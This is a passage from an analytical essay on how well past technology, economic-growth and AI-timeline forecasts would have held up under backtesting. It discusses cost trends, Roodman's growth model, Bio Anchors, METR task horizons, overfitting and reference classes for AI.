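The method can also estimate the chance that one technology will undercut another. Suppose a rival to solar panels costs a third as much and its price never changes. If solar continues to get 10 percent cheaper each year, it should catch up in about 11 years. With the 33 years of price data that Farmer and Lafond had for solar, the method gives solar about a 78 percent chance of being cheaper than its rival after 20 years. They used the same data to forecast the real price of solar modules, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with roughly a 5 percent chance that the price will be as high as it was in 2013.

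### The technologies that were left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this from the whole price record, including years that a forecaster at the vantage date could not have seen. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity in the United States, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year over the period covered. In the 1960s someone might well have put nuclear power on a list of technologies that were about to get cheaper. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that kept improving, which is a more comfortable question than the one a forecaster faces. (Whole technologies that failed, and so left no price record at all, are a further problem for choosing practice cases.)

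About three quarters of the remaining 53 were chemicals or metals, and many of those records come from a consulting firm's 1972 book. Lafond and colleagues say a very similar set isn't a representative sample, because it consists of experience curves that someone thought worth publishing. Most of the records are also short. A twenty-year hindcast needs at least 26 years of prices, and only a handful of technologies have that many, so the long-range results depend heavily on a few products such as milk, transistors and aluminium.

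Price data also leave out quality. A 1970 television was both better and cheaper than a 1950 one. Farmer and Lafond argue that such defects add noise, so cleaner data would probably make trends look more reliable. This seems right for the products they tested. But cleaner data doesn't help with a technology that is changing into something else, because nobody can say what counts as one unit.

Within these limits, the trends were surprisingly steady. When Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on 16 yearly changes instead of 4, the errors shrank about as much as they would have if the drift had never changed. If the trends had often broken down, forecasts based only on recent years would have been more accurate.

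### Marking a century of predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made about technology in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy a little at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

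O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter, breaks Wise's results down into 18 areas. Of 22 forecasts about housing, 18 percent were right, compared with 78 percent of 18 forecasts about new materials. The median area had 45 percent right, and half of the areas were between 38 and 51 percent. If most areas had about 20 forecasts, chance alone would produce about that much spread, so the order in the middle of the list probably means little. Housing and materials are further from the median than chance would usually explain. The chapter calls the results "much better than chance", but as with most old forecasts, nobody knows how many a careless guesser would have got right.

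Individual forecasters have sometimes done much better. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80 percent of the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. That is a generous standard, but critics still read the book because so much of it came true. A reader in 1901 looking for a forecaster to trust would have had to pick Wells out from everyone else writing about the future.

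The best-known set of forecasts from later in the century is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate them. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay". About 45 percent passed. The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts straight to the home. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging were rated lowest.

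Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of their list of a hundred "very likely" innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, though he admits that the book is ambiguous. If they had given each innovation a 92 percent chance, their Brier score would have been 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. They were overconfident even on a milder reading. They listed another 25 innovations as less likely, at odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the hundred "very likely" ones had a better chance than that.

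About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50 percent. Albright attributes the difference to computing trends that were already visible in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener only had to assume they would continue. If so, they were using the trend rule without writing down the formula. But the forecasts about computers may also have been easier, since "pervasive business use of computers" could come true in many more ways than hibernation for months.

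*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar gap. Its 81 forecasts of land warfare in 2020 came from five works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists who worked for the US Army marked each forecast they felt competent to judge, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The marks averaged 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

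The five works didn't always agree. One predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted lasers that could shoot down aircraft. The set therefore could not have scored 100 percent, and someone who had read all five in 1999 would still have had to decide which to believe. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters, partly because they had removed the forecasters' hedges, turning statements such as "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" into "X will be available". This was unfair to anyone who had hedged, and it means we can't use the exercise to judge whether they hedged by the right amount.

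### Why one study finds 14 percent and another 76

Kott and Perconti mention an earlier study by Fye and colleagues (2013) in which only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead were successful. The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed looked further ahead and seem to have been five times as accurate, but most of that gap could come from differences in how the two studies scored forecasts.

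Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. Kott and Perconti asked whether a working system existed by 2020 in any country, even as a tested prototype that no army had bought. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robotic scout vehicles by 2020, and the first one passed its tests in 2008. Kott and Perconti would give this forecast the top score. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the vehicle arrived 12 years early and their rule allows an error of only seven and a half years on a 25-year forecast.

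The lenient rule is reasonable because Kott and Perconti wanted to test forecasts of technology alone, and whether an army buys a weapon depends on wars and budgets. But the rule suits a research manager better than someone forecasting a transition, who needs to know how quickly a working product will spread.

Kott and Perconti cite one study whose results can be compared with chance. In 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios about mental health care, nine that people expected to happen and nine that they did not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Random guessing, with a 50% chance of being right on each scenario, would get 13 or more right about once in twenty attempts. The result is some evidence of foresight, but the test was very small.

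None of these studies penalizes forecasters for developments they failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own work and of the whole field. A forecaster whose ten predicted inventions all appeared would score 100 percent even if she missed the most important one.

### Experts or trend lines?

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the largest comparison of methods. Open Philanthropy commissioned it from the firm behind the 14 percent figure. Mullins's team collected 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents, including United Nations population projections, NASA studies and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. They could check 435 of the forecasts, and analysed 423 after removing outliers. As before, a forecast of an event counted as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30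 percent of the horizon, which allowed an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year forecast.

Forecasts based on trends, whether in numbers or in looser judgements about where things were heading, were more accurate than forecasts based on expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten, perhaps because the scoring rule gave them more room for error. Mullins also tried and failed to build a model that used a forecast's method, subject, horizon and origin to predict whether it would succeed.

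The result about trends may only reflect that the experts in the sample had harder questions, since methods weren't assigned to questions at random. People who project populations extend trends, and populations change slowly, while an organisation that wants to know about something with no past record has to ask experts. One of the 16 documents was a 1964 RAND Corporation study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. The vague forecast about "reliable" weather forecasts came from that study.

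In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the Open Philanthropy review that found old forecasts hard to learn from, Muehlhauser (2019) also doubts that every method in the study beat uninformed guessing, because he does not find its model of such guessing convincing. Mullins's team also could not verify more than two fifths of the forecasts that had seemed clear enough to check. If well-documented subjects are easier to forecast, the unverified forecasts might have done worse.

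Cost forecasts allow a closer comparison, because experts and formulas can predict the same number. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. They suspect that experts share the same information, follow each other and sometimes have a stake in the answer. But they dropped nuclear power from their own test, so the experts' failure here doesn't show that the formula would have done better.

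On solar power, the experts and the formula differ mainly in how sure they are. In one survey, individual experts gave ranges for the future cost of solar electricity that looked narrow next to the formula's range for modules, though the two quantities aren't quite the same, since the cost of solar electricity also includes land, wiring and labour. In another survey, experts' estimates of the chance that modules would cost less than 30 cents per watt by 2030 were broadly in line with the formula's estimate of about 75 percent. The formula's clearest advantage is that its margin of error has been checked on thousands of past forecasts, while few experts have had theirs checked that way.

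Farmer and Lafond recommend using both formulas and expert judgement. An expert can start from the formula's trend and adjust it for things the formula leaves out, such as a new law, a war or a factory that is about to open. Retrodiction could test whether these adjustments help. Participants would see a price record up to the vantage date, along with the formula's forecast, and would score points only for improving on that forecast, much as Pastcasting users do by improving on the crowd's. The records would need new names and units, because participants who recognised memory chips would already know that they became very cheap.

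When there is no trend to extend, forecasters often reason by analogy. The National Research Council describes a structured version in which at least five experts each list past cases and rate how similar they are to the current one. An organiser then applies a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated case. The council cites research in which this kind of structure made analogies more accurate. A fixed rule keeps people from picking whichever analogy supports what they already think, though knowing how the past cases turned out may still bias their ratings.

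### From a falling price to a changed factory

The hindcasts support only cost forecasts for products that are already on sale, with costs that have been falling for some years and output that is growing. Researchers have found similar exponential trends in performance, such as computing speed, but the hindcasts almost entirely tested forecasts of cost. Models of economic growth and trends in the length of tasks that AI can do need to be tested separately.

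Forecasting how fast a technology will spread is a different problem, and forecasters often approach it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the early years of adoption. The National Research Council describes two standard versions of this curve. One of them, the Fisher-Pry curve, produced a forecast of 95 percent for 1919 in the factory-power exercise, when the true share was 53 percent.

The same curve does better when fitted to later data. A fit to the shares for 1899 and 1909 gives a forecast of 68 percent for 1919. A fit to the shares for 1909 and 1919 gives 80 percent for 1929, very close to the true 78. But a straight line does about as well on the same data, forecasting 45 percent for 1919 and 82 percent for 1929. The choice of curve mattered a great deal in 1900, when motors had less than 5 percent of the market, but hardly at all by 1919. This is only one technology, and a famous success,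 but it suggests that adoption curves are least reliable early in a transition, when forecasters would most like to use them.

One report about adoption dates is encouraging. TechCast, a long-running project, forecasts the year in which 30 percent of users in industrial countries will have adopted a technology. According to Kott and Perconti, the project found that its forecasts ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. However, experts also seem to have decided whether a technology had reached 30 percent, and they might have been lenient with forecasts they knew about.

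Forecasters can't extrapolate the price or adoption rate of an invention that doesn't exist yet. The language models that Wu and colleagues tested were close to chance at predicting whether a scientific advance would happen. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts outside computing also did poorly, so there is little reason to be confident in human forecasters either. A better method may exist, but none of these studies has identified one.

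Wise found that Americans' predictions about the social effects of new technologies were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technologies themselves. A forecaster in 1900 who correctly predicted the spread of electric motors could still have been wrong about the return on capital, which also depended on how managers rearranged their factories.

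## Would models of whole transformations have passed the same test?

Researchers could test the price rules on dozens of products, but methods for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive mostly extend quantities that have only one history, such as the output of the world economy, the computing power of the largest machines, or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Researchers can still run these methods from earlier dates, but each run gives only a few results, usually about something other than that arrival.

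### World output since 10,000 BCE

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. A model with a constant growth rate can't reproduce that. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy. In words and rough symbols,

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks.

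Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest in things that raise future output, and δ is a constant gain or loss, for example from knowledge that people forget. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. The usual explanation is that a larger economy can pay for more new ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. The full equation is

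dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW,

where dY is the change in output over a tiny stretch of time dt, dW is a random step, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because of the random steps, the same equation can produce many different histories from one starting point. In some of them the wheel arrives a thousand years early.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks and could grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* puts the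 forecast in a more usable form: a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

Roodman checked the model against history in two ways. First, he fitted it to all the data and simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This match is less impressive than it looks, because he had fitted the model to the same data.

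The second check is a backtest. Roodman (2020) illustrates it with the year 1820 in his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. The actual 1820 figure, $741 billion, fell at the 95th percentile of these paths, so only about one in twenty had produced more. He then added the 1820 figure to the data, forecast the next observation, for 1870, and continued in this way to 2019.

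If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100. But the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 all fell above the 90th percentile, even though the forecasts for 1870 and 1913 already used data from the early Industrial Revolution. In a series of 14 independent observations, three in a row would land that high by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The four observations since 1990 were all low, and the technical paper dates the run of low values from 1960.

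So the model would have underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and overestimated it in recent decades. The second error directly affects the forecast for 2047. If we leave out the shocks and δ, an economy growing at rate g reaches infinity in 1/(B × g) years. To reach infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, it would have needed to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. A doubling in 19 years is only about 3.7 percent a year, and starting from that rate moves the date to about 2069.

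The backtest also provides no evidence about the agricultural revolution. The fitting procedure often failed for dates before about 1500 because there were so few early observations. Roodman had also filled gaps in the record for those centuries by assuming that income per person rose along with population, so some of the smoothness of the early data comes from that assumption.

The one real forecast of this kind dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and extended it to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. In a forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a commenter described a similar failure in a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which population growth rises with population. The model fitted the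 record well until a couple of centuries ago, then stopped working because people stopped turning higher incomes into more children. The commenter considered such failure natural for models of early growth.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a possible answer. It argues that if new ideas get harder to find, steady growth already requires an exponentially growing population of people looking for them. We would then not expect growth to speed up after 1880 unless rising output also raised the population fast enough. AI systems that could do research might restore the link between output and the number of researchers, since money could then buy more of them. This argument would explain the low values since 1960, but it was proposed after those values were known, so they can't also count as evidence for it.

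### Describing the past and forecasting from it

The two checks answer different questions, which Korzekwa (2020) distinguishes in *Description vs simulated prediction*: how progress happened, and how well we would have predicted it if we had tried. He was working on a study by the research group AI Impacts of sudden jumps in technology, defined there as advances at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend. In most cases, but not all, the two questions led to the same calculation.

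Steamships kept getting faster at crossing the Atlantic. Data that include voyages after the first transatlantic flight show a linear trend, on which ships would have needed about 500 years to match the aeroplane's speed. Before that flight, the trend could just as well have been exponential. A forecaster who assumed so would have expected ships to reach that speed much sooner, and the aeroplane would have been far less than 500 years ahead of her forecast. Using the linear trend in a backtest would be outcome leakage, because the data that rule out an exponential trend came later.

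The transatlantic telegraph shows the opposite problem: the trend leaves out something that people at the time knew. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports that the first cable, in 1858, was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and that the second, in 1866, was another of 1,335 years. The first cable worked very badly and lasted six weeks. The second worked about as well as good cables elsewhere already did. As Korzekwa points out, a forecaster working between the two would have asked how soon someone would pay for another attempt and how long it would take to get a normal cable working. She might have expected the second cable within a few years, though extrapolating the trend would have put its performance more than a millennium away.

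A method can therefore fail a backtest that a well-informed person would have passed. Roodman's model gave world output about a 5 percent chance of being as high as it was in 1820, but we can't infer from this what someone who had seen the early cotton mills would have predicted. A method can also pass because it uses information that people lacked at the time. Nobody in 1700 had estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, because scholars first compiled them in the twentieth century. Korzekwa notes that in 1945 probably nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes, although any historian can now look them up.

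AI Impacts mostly chose to describe what happened. Its descriptions are easier to reuse and to compare across technologies, and they don't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. Korzekwa grants that good answers about what a forecaster would have thought might be more valuable for forecasting. Anyone who wants to know whether a method works needs those answers.

### Counting the brain's operations

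Another family of forecasts starts from biology. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. His accurate forecast of computing speed did not help him predict when human-level AI would arrive.

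The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. It estimates how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain, how much computation training it would take, and when someone could afford it. Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, lists its results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052, and almost 80 percent by 2100.

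Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, uses an imaginary dialogue that starts with Moravec and ends with Open Philanthropy to argue that such methods would have failed at every earlier date. On his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. They can't infer the third from the brain, because engineers will use computation differently from biology. He compares that inference to reasoning that since a brain runs on 20 watts, AI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts.

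Cotra's report assumes that better methods halve the computation needed for a given task every two or three years. Yudkowsky tests this assumption on the past. At that rate, methods would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a programmer using only 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power. The same programmer should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which DeepMind built in the 2010s. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false. In 2006 researchers could hardly train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computing power did not help them much.

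This is a good objection to treating progress in methods as a steady reduction in the computing power needed, but it doesn't show whether the forecast date is too early or too late. If new methods make tasks possible that no amount of computing power could have achieved before, the wait might be shorter or longer than the report's formula implies, depending on when the methods arrive.

Yudkowsky's broader complaint is that someone looking back can choose among a thousand trends and find one that continued up to the present. He doesn't recall anyone in earlier years identifying the trends that led to the AI of 2020. He expects people in 2040 to say that everything since 2020 followed a trend, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

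The dialogue also raises a serious objection to Yudkowsky's own view. He thinks estimates based on biology are too high, because engineers find more efficient methods than evolution did. Applied in 1988, that view would seem to imply that human-level AI would come before 2010. He concedes that the objection has some weight, but answers that the right response to Moravec would have been "I don't know". He did not say so at the time. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would rapidly improve itself.

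Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that critics had misunderstood the report's purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he concedes most of the specific weaknesses that people had pointed out but still finds the method useful. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* makes the same distinction between bounding and pinpointing. The argument for a bound is that a certain amount of computation would probably be enough, so AI should arrive by the time people can afford that much computation. The bound can hold even if engineers end up using some other method.

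A backtest of a bound, unlike a backtest of a date, should count only a late arrival as a failure. Moravec's estimate fails even when read as a bound, since machines were fast enough by 2008 and human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra's report includes the cost of training a brain-sized network as well as running it, which makes its bound much looser, and that date has not passed yet. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky mentions a test that could have given a result earlier. If matching a brain's operations were enough, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the agility and eyesight of a spider. A researcher could repeat this test with a series of small brains, but would have to decide what counts as matching a spider before looking at the results.

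Alexander's 2026 article *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the report was right that larger training runs would produce much more capable systems, and that its assumptions have mostly held up better than those of its challengers. But he no longer finds its date in the 2050s plausible, and he puts the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He is judging a forecast whose outcome nobody knows yet. The report gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, so its arrival that year would be unlikely under the forecast but hardly absurd.

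### The length of tasks that AI can do

Since 2025 many forecasts have used a more direct measure, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published the next month, relied partly on a curve in which doublings get faster. In one version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. As in Roodman's model, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. If the current doubling takes six months, the whole series takes 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

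Such a curve also implies that earlier doublings were slower. If, for illustration, the horizon was one hour in early 2025 and the next doubling took six months, the previous ten doublings would have taken about nine years. AI would then have had a horizon of three or four seconds in late 2015. With a steady doubling time of seven months, it would have reached that horizon in 2019, which is roughly what METR found.

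In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal made an objection of this kind, arguing that the *AI 2027* curve, run backwards with the forecasters' own settings, did not match METR's older measurements. Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought faster doublings were likely. One argument for them is that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If so, the acceleration might show up only in long tasks, and measurements of short tasks would be weak evidence against the curve and no evidence for it.

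A steady doubling time is easier to check. Take METR's estimate of 207 days and start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and which had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 273 days later. The forecast for that date is

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes.

METR measured 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from about 170 to 730. The forecast was too low by a factor of two and fell just below the interval. In March 2026, METR corrected recent results downward by up to 20 percent, which would still leave at least 256 minutes.

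METR also changed its tasks. The 207 days came from its original suite, while the 60 and 320 minutes both come from a larger suite, with more long tasks, that it introduced in January 2026. The new tasks explain little of the miss, since Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the original suite. But the interval around that score ran from under two hours to over twenty, which includes the forecast, so a researcher using the older tasks would have called the result compatible with the trend. The 60-minute starting value also brings a little later information into the forecast. METR's paper had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, which would have given a forecast of about 125 minutes.

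The same paper mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, and some forecasters already preferred a doubling time of about four months. That doubling time would have given about 280 minutes, close to the result. Someone could now claim that AI progress in 2025 was on trend, or that it was far above trend, and support either claim with a rule that existed beforehand. Applying either rule counts as a forecast only if the forecaster chose it by February.

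### What would a pass prove?

Philosophers of science say a theory accommodates a fact if its author adjusted the theory to fit, and predicts the fact if it gives the right answer without such adjustment. John Worrall argues that a fact the author already knew can still count as a prediction, provided she didn't use it to build the theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, but Einstein did not tune general relativity to produce the drift, so the drift was good evidence for his theory. Philosophers call this use-novelty, and it is why old events can test a forecasting method.

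By this standard, Roodman's backtest is partly a prediction. He fitted the model without the 1820 figure when he forecast output for that year. But he chose the form of the equation in 2020, knowing that growth had accelerated, and a person in 1700 would have had little reason to choose it. Farmer and Lafond's margin of error for technology prices has a similar weakness, because they chose one of its settings to fit the forecast errors they had observed.

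Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that any set of data contains some noise, and a flexible model can fit the noise as well as the pattern. In the electrification of factories, for example, an S-shaped curve with one extra term to let its speed change can pass exactly through the electric motors' shares for 1889, 1899 and 1909. It then forecasts 45 percent for both 1919 and 1929, when the true shares were 53 and 78 percent, and a steep decline by 1939.

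Hitchcock and Sober allow that a model fitted to all the data may forecast just as well as one tested by prediction, if the modeller takes care to penalise needless complexity. Successful prediction is most valuable when outsiders can't see how much adjusting went on. Roodman's model has only four adjustable numbers, which limits how much noise it can fit. An informal method, such as judging which trends matter, may have dozens of adjustable parts that nobody has written down.

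Even a simple method can pass by luck if its author tried many others. Suppose a researcher tests 100 variants of a forecasting rule on ten yes-or-no questions about past transformations, and every variant just guesses at random. The chance that a given variant gets nine or more right is 11/1,024, or about 1.1 percent. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 11/1,024)^100 ≈ 66 percent.

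The researcher could probably publish a rule with a 90 percent success rate, but it would get about five of the next ten questions right, a problem known as backtest overfitting. The calculation assumes that the variants guess independently. Real variants tend to resemble each other, which makes it less likely that one of them will score that well by luck.

Investors have the same problem with trading rules. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated that a researcher with five years of data who tries more than about 45 independent versions of a strategy is almost certain to find one that looks good but is worthless. They want researchers to report how many versions they tried, because readers can't judge the best result without that number.

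More questions would make the test much harder to pass by luck. If the 100 random variants faced 40 questions instead of ten, the chance that any of them got 90 percent right would be about one in 100,000. A researcher studying prices can add products to get more cases, and can set some aside until she has settled on a rule. Someone studying whole transformations has far fewer cases. Roodman considered testing his model separately on continents that had little contact before 1500. But Eurasia accounts for most of the world total, so its record is hardly a separate test, and the records for the Americas and Africa were too short and uncertain to use.

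## Which past transitions belong in the practice set?

There are too few whole transformations to test a forecasting method on, so an organiser has to fill the practice set with other cases. To choose them, she has to decide what AI is an example of. It could be the next general-purpose technology, a sudden jump in performance, the start of a new era of economic growth, or the latest of many attempts to automate thinking. Each answer gives a different reference class and base rate.

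### Four things AI might be a case of

In a 2005 book, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Their paper *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* defends a long list against scholars who recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution (steam, electricity and, less certainly, information technology). About 14 of the 24 date from the late eighteenth century or later, or roughly one every 17 years, while three in the same period would be one every 80 years or so. If such technologies arrive at random but at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more within 20 years is 69 percent using the long list and 22 percent using the list of three.

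Neither figure is the chance of transformative AI, because a general-purpose technology can spread widely without transforming the economy. Bekar and colleagues count even lasers as a general-purpose technology. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, but lasers fitted into the existing economy without disrupting it.

Someone more interested in how suddenly AI might advance could study past jumps in performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. In 12 of the trends, a single event clearly produced at least as much progress as a century at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, added roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. But many of the records span centuries, and the average trend had only about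 one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, any given measure of AI performance would have about a 1 percent chance of a large jump in a decade.

Even this may be too high, because AI Impacts (2019) was looking for jumps. It acknowledges that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the set is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted jumps in a wider list and found a probable big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. According to a comment on it, AI Impacts had examined seven of the apparent big jumps and confirmed three. If the same share of the 12 were confirmed, about one technology in ten would have had a large jump.

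The kind of measure also matters. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of the 16 measures that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six that came close to measuring how well a product serves its purpose, such as how well a treatment works against syphilis. An AI system's test score might therefore jump without a similar jump in the system's usefulness.

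A third class is changes in the growth rate of the whole economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three eras of exponential growth. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote because, he says, industry was still replacing the older economy. The model's growth rate under industry is about 144 times its rate under farming, and another increase of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about 16 days.

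The date of the next change depends on how one counts growth. If each era ends after adding about as much growth as earlier eras did, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If one counts only the growth of an era's own way of producing after it becomes dominant, the dates are 2067 and 2075. Hanson also ran a backtest with data up to 1900. His preferred model estimated the industrial era's doubling time almost exactly, at 6.4 years, but predicted that industry would become dominant in about 2060 instead of 2020. It forecast that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. Hanson, like Roodman with his model of world output, knew the later history when he chose the equation.

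Hanson also looks for evidence in prehistory in his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*. His model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was established, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites archaeological finds that seem to support this, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artifacts typical of much later sites. This resembles predicting what a closed archive holds, but Hanson doesn't report assigning a probability before the finds, so nobody can score the prediction.

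Finally, AI belongs to a long line of attempts to automate thinking. There is no agreed list, but it could include the seventeenth-century philosophers who tried to express reasoning in symbols, Charles Babbage's unfinished Analytical Engine, the research programme that began at a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules. There have been perhaps a dozen large efforts, and none of the earlier efforts automated thinking in general. The record is much better for single tasks, since machines took over arithmetic and later beat people at chess. Progress on a task can also be gradual. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

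| Reference class | Approximate size | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 24 on the long list, two or three since the Industrial Revolution on the short one | A new one every 17 to 80 years, usually without an industrial revolution |
| Large jumps in performance | 12 of 38 trends | About a 1% chance per decade for any one measure |
| Changes of growth era | Two, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an era | A new era within about a century, with output doubling in weeks |
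| Attempts to automate thinking | Perhaps a dozen large efforts | Success at one task after another, but no general success so far |

A forecaster could accept all four rows, because they are relevant to different questions. The frequency of general-purpose technologies is weak evidence of how fast the economy would grow after transformative AI, and Hanson's eras don't help much in predicting whether a test score will jump next year. The organiser therefore has to decide which question about AI she wants people to practise answering before she chooses a class.

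### From a reference class to a date

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how to use a reference class to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a given year. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counts each year of research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI but did not.

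Laplace's rule is the simplest way to learn from a run of failures. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year without AGI from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failure, n is 64, and the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance in the following year and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

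Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a number N from a reference class, where 1/N is the chance of success in the first year. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1).

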